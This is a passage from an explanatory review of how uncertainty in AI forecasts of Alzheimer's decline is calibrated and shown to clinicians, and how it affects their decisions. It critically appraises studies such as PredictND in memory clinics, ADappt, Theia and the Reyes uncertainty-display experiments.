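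Raising the target coverage to 95% widens the band shared by all patients, so it covers more of the heavy tail. For people with two copies of APOE4, the shared band's coverage rose from 86.7% to 95.6%. But separate bands for each group require more past patients at the 95% target, and rare groups have too few.

Tassopoulou and colleagues had already found that shared bands fell short of 90% coverage for people with MCI, people with two copies of APOE4 and Asian participants. Their separate bands for each group reached 90% in every group. They calibrated on about 400 people, compared with about 73 at a time in the audit, which suggests that separate bands work when there are enough past patients. The two studies are not fully independent, since both used ADNI.

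### Repairs and wider bands

Zhong and colleagues' fix starts by giving each group its own band, which deals with heavy tails. To base each band on more past errors, they divide the participants into ten parts and train ten models, each leaving out a different part, so that each person's errors come from a model that wasn't trained on their data. This raised the typical number of visits used to set a band from about 17 to 78. They also keep each group's band at least as wide as the shared one, which protects groups that are still too small.

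The repaired bands reached their target in 91% of the combinations. They were typically about 1.2 times as wide as a shared band calibrated on the same pooled errors, but for people with more severe symptoms the 90% band was 2.1 times as wide. For these people, if the shared band around a forecast of 22 on a 30-point test ran from 18 to 26, the repaired band would run from about 14 to the top of the scale. The wider band would reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but it would hardly help a doctor decide whether the patient will need care at home.

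The band is this wide partly because it has to cover 26 measurements at once, and the least predictable one determines its width. A doctor who needs only two cognitive scores can use a narrower band. Pooling errors from ten models lowers the mathematically guaranteed coverage from 90% to roughly 80%, although coverage in the tests was much higher.

The repair did not fully work for people with several risk factors. Among ADNI participants who had both APOE4 and more severe symptoms, a shared 90% band covered 64% of visits. The repaired band covered 86% and was 2.2 times as wide. It was based on only about 12 past visits, and recalculation cannot make up for the lack of data from more patients.

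### Products for memory clinics

Few of these models have reached patients. Kornilova and colleagues cite a review of Alzheimer's prediction models in which only 10.1% of the papers had tested a model in a clinical setting. They single out the Predictive Prognostic Model as an exception. It forecasts a person's cognitive decline, and researchers have validated it in memory clinics. They praise the model's transparency, which lets doctors see how it reaches a forecast but not how far the forecast might be wrong.

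An authorised tool may still give no confidence figure for each patient, because US and European rules don't explicitly require one. A clinic considering the Predictive Prognostic Model, or an authorised product such as Darmiyan's BrainSee, should therefore ask whether the doctor sees a range or only a score. If there is a range, the clinic should also ask how often it has contained the true outcome for patients like its own, including those with severe symptoms or two copies of APOE4.

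## Studies of people using Alzheimer's forecasts

Researchers have tested dementia forecasts on old records far more often than they have tested them on doctors. Even for diagnosis, where the answer usually comes sooner, Byeon (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, found 71 studies of AI tools, only eight of which compared a tool with physicians. For forecasts, the most informative evidence comes from a 2019 study of PredictND with real patients and a 2026 study that directly showed uncertainty in two ways. Only the 2019 study measured whether doctors' forecasts came true, and its screen showed uncertainty indirectly.

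### PredictND in four memory clinics

Bruun and colleagues recruited patients in 2015 and 2016, and analysed 199 with MCI and 230 with unconfirmed memory complaints. For each patient, one of eight clinicians made the usual assessment, predicted the diagnosis at follow-up and rated their confidence in that prediction from 0 to 100%. The same clinician later reviewed the same information with the PredictND screen, which shows the disease state index (DSI) and the coloured boxes behind it, and made a second prediction. The typical gap between the two predictions was 28 days, but for a quarter of the patients it was about four months or more.

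Follow-up lasted 1.7 years on average, and the clinician who made the final diagnosis did not know the predictions. A prediction counted as correct if the patient moved to a worse category as predicted, or stayed out of one as predicted. The counts and the last row of this table follow from the published rates and may be off by one or so:

| | Clinician without the tool | Clinician with the tool | Tool alone |
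|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 429 patients | 76% | 77% | 79% |
| Patients identified, of the 84 who progressed | 56 | 50 | 53 |
| False alarms, among the 345 who did not | 73 | 65 | 59 |
| Correct, 203 patients with a DSI of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8 | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Correct, 226 patients with a DSI in between | 65% | 63% | 64% |

Overall accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher with the tool (95% interval −3.0 to +3.9). Clinicians changed their prediction for 56 patients after seeing the tool, 29 from wrong to right and 27 from right to wrong.

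With the tool, clinicians raised eight fewer false alarms but missed six more of the people who went on to progress, all of whom had MCI. Bruun and colleagues see the tool's main value in reassuring patients who are unlikely to get worse, but for the people with MCI, some of that reassurance was mistaken. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, which accuracy does not measure.

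Accuracy is also a poor guide here because 80% of the patients did not progress. A clinician who predicted "stable" for everyone would have been right 80% of the time, more often than any figure in the first row, but would have identified nobody who was about to decline. The tool did beat this baseline for the 203 patients with extreme values. About 185 of them did not progress, so predicting "stable" every time would have been 91% accurate, compared with 90% for the unaided clinicians and 96% for the tool.

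The short follow-up also makes some predictions look wrong when they were only early. The 76-year-old woman whose dementia appeared a year after the study ended had a DSI of 0.51. Her clinician first predicted that she would stay stable, then predicted dementia after seeing the tool. The study had to count this as a change for the worse, although the second prediction later came true. Some predictions that were counted as right must also have turned out wrong later. The published rates imply that about 35 of the 56 changes were towards "stable", and some of those patients will have progressed after the study ended.

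### Following the score when it was extreme

For the 203 patients with extreme values, clinicians using the tool made about 188 correct predictions, and the tool alone made about 195. The clinicians' improvement with the tool was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the tool's advantage over unaided clinicians was (p = 0.004). Bruun and colleagues conclude that clinicians could have trusted the tool more in these cases. This is under-reliance, whereas most experiments with planted errors found over-reliance.

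For the 226 patients with intermediate values, clinicians' correct predictions fell from about 146 to 142 after they saw the tool. Both this drop of four and the gain of six among patients with extreme values could easily be due to chance. But the drop is also what we would expect if clinicians let the score influence them even when it contained little information.

Clinician A in the 100-case example followed the AI only when its confidence was high. If the PredictND clinicians had done the same, they would have been right for about 195 + 146 = 341 patients, 11 more than they were with the tool. Always following the tool would have given about 339. This estimate uses the tool's overall accuracy of 79%, which implies that it was right for about 64% of the middle group, rather than the 58% implied by assuming it only matched the clinicians' 76%. The clinicians were hardly more accurate than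 the tool on the middle group, so they resembled clinician B more than clinician A. A perfect display of the tool's uncertainty would have helped them mainly by getting them to follow it at the extremes.

The PredictND screen did not show clinicians how often the index was right at a given value. They saw a value such as 0.06 or 0.51 and had to judge how much weight to give it. A line such as "correct for 96% of patients with values in this range" might have reduced the under-reliance, but nobody has tested this with this tool. The hospital would also need to calculate the figure from new patients, because the 96% comes from the same 203 people.

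### Who became more confident

Clinicians' confidence in their decisions rose by an average of 4 points on the 100-point scale after they saw the tool (p < 0.0001). It rose by 7 points for extreme values and fell by 2 for middle values, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference between these two changes was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect could be large in individual cases. A 46-year-old man with a family history of early dementia had trouble finding words, but his DSI was only 0.06. His clinician's confidence that he would stay stable rose from 55% to 80%, and he was still stable after 18 months. For a 74-year-old man with MCI and a DSI of 0.78, confidence in a prediction of dementia rose by 30 points, and he had dementia within a year.

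So clinicians did respond to the certainty that the score implied, and in the right direction. The more demanding test is whether their confidence rose more when they were right than when they were wrong:

| | Confidence when right: before, after | Confidence when wrong: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory complaints only | 72, 79 | 61, 63 |
| MCI | 60, 62 | 60, 61 |

For people with unconfirmed memory complaints, clinicians' confidence became a better guide to which of their predictions were right after they saw the tool. Most of these people were likely to stay stable anyway, and only 9% progressed. A forecast matters most for people with mild cognitive impairment. For this group, clinicians were about as confident in their wrong predictions as in their right ones, both before and after seeing the tool, so it did not help them recognise when their forecast might fail.

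Clinicians also rated their confidence as low, moderate or high. Confidence rose a level for 106 patients, and Bruun and colleagues point out that 78% of these increases were for correct predictions. That is close to the 77% of all predictions that were correct. Confidence rose for 25% of the correct predictions and 23% of the wrong ones, so an increase said almost nothing about whether the clinician was right.

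The extra confidence may have been justified. Averaged over all patients, confidence rose from about 65% to 70%, while 76% to 77% of the predictions were correct. If clinicians meant their ratings as probabilities, they were underconfident at first, and the tool brought their confidence closer to the share of predictions that were correct. But they were rating how confident they felt, and a clinician who marks 65% may not mean that 65 of 100 such predictions will come true.

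*Impact of a Clinical Decision Support Tool on Dementia Diagnostics* (2019), from the same project, found much the same pattern for diagnosis. Clinicians using PredictND changed the suspected cause of the symptoms in 13% of 747 patients. Diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly, but confidence rose by 3 points overall and by 7.2 points where the change was correct. The two studies probably share many patients, so they are not independent evidence.

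### The missing second look

Bruun and colleagues never had clinicians repeat an assessment without the tool. A doctor who reconsiders a patient a month later may change the prediction or feel surer of it even without new information. Some of the 56 changes and some of the 4-point rise in confidence may therefore not be due to PredictND. Reconsideration less easily explains why confidence rose for extreme values and not for middle ones, although straightforward cases might also become clearer on reflection. The researchers could have separated the two effects by randomly choosing half the patients for a second assessment without the tool.

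A study of PredictND's forerunner came closer to this comparison. In *Application of the predictad software tool to predict progression*, Simonsen, Mattila and colleagues (2012) gave three clinical raters the records of 140 people with MCI from ADNI. The raters saw the data on screen in four steps, with more test results at each step, and their accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.0%. When they then judged the patients from the same data on paper charts, their accuracy was 63.2%.

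This suggests that the way the tool arranged the results helped, since the data were the same. Practice can't explain the fall, because the paper charts came last, but tiredness might. With only three raters, the result may also depend on how those three work. They had never met the patients, whereas clinicians in the PredictND study had examined each patient before they saw the software, which may be why a similar display added so little there. Two of the PredictND researchers hold shares in the company that owns patents on the method, but the study's modest results give little reason to suspect that this influenced them.

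### Later tools in Dutch memory clinics

Combinostics turned PredictND into a commercial product, which led to a newer prototype. *Use of a digital tool to support the diagnostic process* (van Gils, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 clinicians and 43 patients at five Dutch memory clinics in 2022. The prototype helps with diagnosis and does not forecast decline, but it uses the same kind of index.

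Clinicians used the tool for 34 of the patients. Their average confidence in the diagnosis was 80 out of 100 when they used it and 74 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). They also chose when to use it, so the patients in the two groups may have differed. Nearly half the clinicians still thought the tool had increased their confidence.

In interviews, one clinician questioned the tool's value because its diagnosis matched the one they had made alone. Another saw such agreement as the tool's purpose, and would use it as a check, reconsidering their diagnosis if the results differed. A third often disagreed with the results and blamed incomplete data. That suspicion was reasonable, since only 24 of the 43 patients had both the prototype's memory test and a usable brain scan. The index does not show when tests are missing. With a note of the missing tests, this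 clinician could have known whether the doubt was justified.

Forecasts have been harder to introduce into consultations. ADappt, a website for memory clinics, includes a calculator that estimates the risk that a person with MCI will develop dementia within one, three and five years. In *Usability and feasibility of ADappt* (Hendriksen, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals at four Dutch clinics tested the site over 24 consultations. They used some part of it in 16 of them, but used the risk calculator in only one.

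This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it first appears, because only seven of the consultations were appointments to discuss test results, which the calculator needs, and only four of the 21 patients were known to have MCI. Hendriksen and colleagues also mention practical obstacles. The calculator needed more data entry than the site's other tools, did not save the data when the user left the page, and required a particular memory test that some clinics don't use.

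Ten other professionals tried the site with a fictional patient. They said the calculator increased confidence in discussing a prognosis but might not apply to every clinic's patients. The researchers suggest adding information about how reliable its predictions are, which would answer a question clinicians also raised in the general interviews. Nobody yet knows whether this information would make doctors use the calculator more or use it better.

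Developers still build forecasting tools that don't show uncertainty. *Predicting rates of cognitive and functional decline in Alzheimer's disease* describes Theia, which forecasts a patient's score on a 30-point cognitive test a year ahead. The screen shows the predicted score and a chart of how each input raised or lowered it. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.8 points, and the average patient declined by 1.7 points over the year. A patient forecast to fall from 22 to 20 could easily stay at 22 or drop to 18, but the screen doesn't show doctors that possibility. The developers consulted clinicians about the design, and their published results cover the models' accuracy but not the decisions of doctors who use them.

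### A strip and a shaded picture

Reyes and colleagues tested the display of uncertainty itself. Participants saw ML4VisAD's coloured pictures in two versions:

- In the binary display, only the strip at the edge showed uncertainty, black for high and empty for low.
- The continuous display kept the strip and also changed the colours of the forecast, which were vivid when the model was certain and darker and duller when it was not.

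The first study's analysis included 37 people, mostly graduate students in technical subjects, who rated their knowledge of Alzheimer's at 3.1 out of 10. For each of 12 forecasts, six in each display, they decided whether the patient would stay stable or change category, and when. They then rated their trust and their confidence in the decision out of 10. After each set of six forecasts, they rated four aspects of trust: trustworthiness, reliability, technical competence and personal attachment. About half the participants also read a description of the model and its training data.

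Ten experts with more than ten years' experience in brain imaging and dementia research took part in the second study. They saw six patients twice, once in each display, without being told that the patients were the same. All ten read the description of the model.

| | 37 general participants | 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after each forecast | Binary 7.19, continuous 6.22 (p < 0.05) | Higher with the continuous display when uncertainty was high (p < 0.05) |
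| Reliability, rated after each set | Binary 4.87, continuous 6.92 (p < 0.001) | Binary 2.6, continuous 7.4 (p = 0.047) |
| The other three aspects of trust | No significant differences | Binary 1.6 to 1.8, continuous 8.2 to 8.4 (p < 0.001 for each) |
| Decision confidence | Binary 8.70, continuous 6.83 (p < 0.001) | Higher with the binary display at low (p = 0.003) and high uncertainty (p = 0.014) |

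General participants trusted the binary display more while they were making decisions, but afterwards they rated the continuous one as more reliable. Some said the duller colours made the forecast look blurred and the moment of change harder to see. Reyes and colleagues suggest that people answered the trust question according to how easily they could decide, which would explain why the two ratings differed.

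Both groups were more confident with the binary display. Reyes and colleagues interpret this as a risk of overconfidence and describe the experts' trust in the continuous display as better calibrated. Neither conclusion follows, because they did not report how often participants were right. If participants judged most of the forecasts correctly, their higher confidence matched their accuracy better. Higher trust in highly uncertain forecasts might even be a bad sign if those forecasts were the most likely to be wrong. The experts may have meant that they trusted the system more for showing its uncertainty, but it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether they meant this or that they trusted the forecast.

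The comparison also can't show whether displaying uncertainty is better than hiding it, because every picture included the strip. At least one participant seems to have thought the binary display gave no uncertainty information, perhaps because its strip was empty. The German nurse-scheduling study by Rollwagen and colleagues included a version without uncertainty, and people were more confident with that version than with one showing an uncertainty band.

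The comparison also does not isolate the effect of shading by degree instead of using a yes-or-no mark. The continuous display had two signals where the binary display had one, and the second signal altered the colours that people needed to read the forecast. A person might lose confidence because the model was uncertain or because dull blue is hard to tell from dull green. The experts' results partly support the second explanation, because their confidence was lower with the continuous display even when uncertainty was low and the vivid colours should have reassured them. A cleaner test would have shaded a separate bar and left the forecast unchanged.

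### What the experts' trust ratings may mean

The experts' ratings of the four aspects of trust look like the most striking result in either study, with averages near 2 for one display and near 8 for the other. But for every aspect, the two averages add up to exactly 10, and the spread of the ratings (the standard deviation) is identical for both displays:

| Aspect | Binary average | Continuous average | Spread for both |
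|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 1.8 | 8.2 | 2.04 |
| Reliability | 2.6 | 7.4 | 3.31 |
| Technical competence | 1.6 | 8.4 | 1.84 |
| Personal attachment | 1.8 | 8.2 | 2.35 |

Two separate ratings would almost never produce this pattern four times. The pattern would arise automatically if each expert gave a single answer on a scale from "binary" to "continuous". A mark at 8 would then count as 8 for the continuous display and 2 for the binary one.

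The p-values mostly support this explanation. For reliability, the published value is p = 0.047, which is what a single scale would give. Two unrelated ratings with the same averages and spreads would give about 0.01. The p-values for trustworthiness and technical competence also fit a single scale. The p-value for personal attachment does not quite fit, because a single scale would give about 0.002 and the published value is less than 0.001.

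This remains an inference, because Reyes and colleagues describe the measures as the same ones they used in the first study, where the averages do not add up to 10. If it is right, the binary score of 1.8 means that the experts clearly preferred the continuous display, not that they distrusted the binary forecasts, because the study didn't measure how much they trusted either one.

### Judgements that changed between displays

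Reyes and colleagues report that experts changed their judgement of the same patient between the two displays in 23 of 66 cases (35%). They conclude that the way a screen shows uncertainty affects experts' reasoning. But no expert saw a patient twice in the same display, so we don't know how often they would have changed their judgement anyway. If experts gave a different answer on 30% of second viewings regardless of display, the display would account for only about 5 of the 35 percentage points. The PredictND study has the same problem because it also lacked a second look.

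The paper's counts are inconsistent. Ten experts each judged six patients, which gives 60 pairs of judgements, but the paper reports 66. Its second analysis lists 17 changes in 48 trials with high uncertainty and 10 in 48 trials with low uncertainty, a total of 27 changes rather than the 23 reported in the first.

All 11 changes made when uncertainty was low went in one direction, while 9 of the 12 made when it was high went in the other. Reyes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions, but they tested only the totals, 14 against 9, which don't show this contrast. Random changes of mind would rarely be so one-sided, so the display may have altered how experts read the pictures. However, it isn't clear what the directions stand for, and there were only about three patients at each level of uncertainty. A single picture whose colours looked different in the two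 displays could account for most of the 11 changes.

These judgements also may not closely resemble a doctor's decisions. The participants had no test scores, scans or history, so they could do little except read the forecast from the picture. A doctor in a memory clinic forms a view of the patient first and then decides whether the forecast should change it. Perhaps only a few of the ten experts regularly see patients. They included neurologists, but also data scientists and researchers in imaging, ageing and AI. On average they rated their experience of AI development at 8.0 out of 10 and of Alzheimer's at 6.9.

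### The experts' comments and the six guidelines

The experts' written comments are easier to interpret than their ratings. One wrote that "uncertainty is not a proof of validity" and wanted to see the model tested on data from elsewhere. Another said that uncertainty meant little without information about how the developers had trained the model. Others thought that explanations like those a person would give might increase trust more than a picture of probabilities.

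These objections are sound, and the experts were asking for the kind of evidence that the coverage audit of Alzheimer's forecasts provides.

Reyes and colleagues turn their findings into six guidelines for designers:

| Guideline | Their evidence | How well it supports the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Use continuous displays to help people judge reliability | Higher reliability ratings in both groups | People felt better able to judge; nobody checked whether they were |
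| Use binary displays with caution, mainly for quick sorting of cases | Higher confidence in both groups | Weak without accuracy, since the confidence may have been justified |
| Add short information about the model, with more on request | Higher confidence among general participants who read it; experts' requests | The requests are good evidence of demand; the confidence figures may contain an error |
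| Measure several aspects of trust | Trust and reliability ratings moved in opposite directions | Well supported in the first study |
| Make uncertainty prominent in long-term forecasts | Experts changed about a third of their judgements | Weak, because no patient appeared twice in the same display |
| Combine uncertainty with evidence that the model works | Experts' comments | Sensible, but untested |

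The possible error in the third row concerns average confidence, reported as 6.83 for people who read little about the model and 8.70 for those who read more. These are exactly the averages for the continuous and binary displays, and a copying mistake seems more likely than a coincidence. One standard deviation is also certainly wrong. Experts rated how much extra information they needed with the binary display at 8.8 out of 10, with a reported standard deviation of 7.5, but ten ratings on that scale can't have one above about 5.

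Some of the advice is reasonable regardless of the experiment's results. Designers lose little by telling doctors who was in the training data, and a two-year forecast should not look as certain as a blood test. But the experiment set out to compare binary and continuous displays, and a clinic should not choose between them based on these results.

### Trust, confidence and decisions in the two studies

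Neither study provides firm evidence about practising clinicians' trust. Bruun and colleagues did not ask clinicians to rate their trust, but the clinicians' choices suggest that they relied too little on the tool when its score was extreme. Reyes and colleagues asked about trust in several ways, and the general participants gave opposite answers depending on when they were asked. An expert's preference for a shaded picture would not show whether they would follow a reliable forecast.

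The evidence on decision confidence is better, because both studies found clear changes. In the PredictND study, clinicians became more confident when the score was extreme and, if anything, slightly less confident when it was in the middle. This matched the tool's accuracy, which was higher for extreme scores. Even so, clinicians' confidence did not become a better guide to their errors in people with MCI. In the study of shaded pictures, experts were less confident at both levels of uncertainty.

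Only the PredictND study recorded whether changes in decisions were improvements, and the improvements and losses almost cancelled out. The 35% of judgements that changed in the experts' study can't be compared with PredictND's 13%, because the experts were reading pictures while the clinicians were reconsidering patients they had examined. Neither study recorded what the doctors would do next, such as order a spinal-fluid test, arrange an earlier follow-up or tell a patient to plan for dementia. A forecast can help with these choices without changing the predicted diagnosis.

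Researchers could test the effect of showing uncertainty on records from past ADNI participants, whose outcomes are already known. Memory-clinic doctors would forecast each participant's course from first-visit records. One group would see a model's forecast alone, and another would see the same forecast with its uncertainty. The researchers could score every answer immediately instead of waiting years. They could also show doctors some patients twice with the same display, to measure how often doctors change their minds for reasons unrelated to the display.
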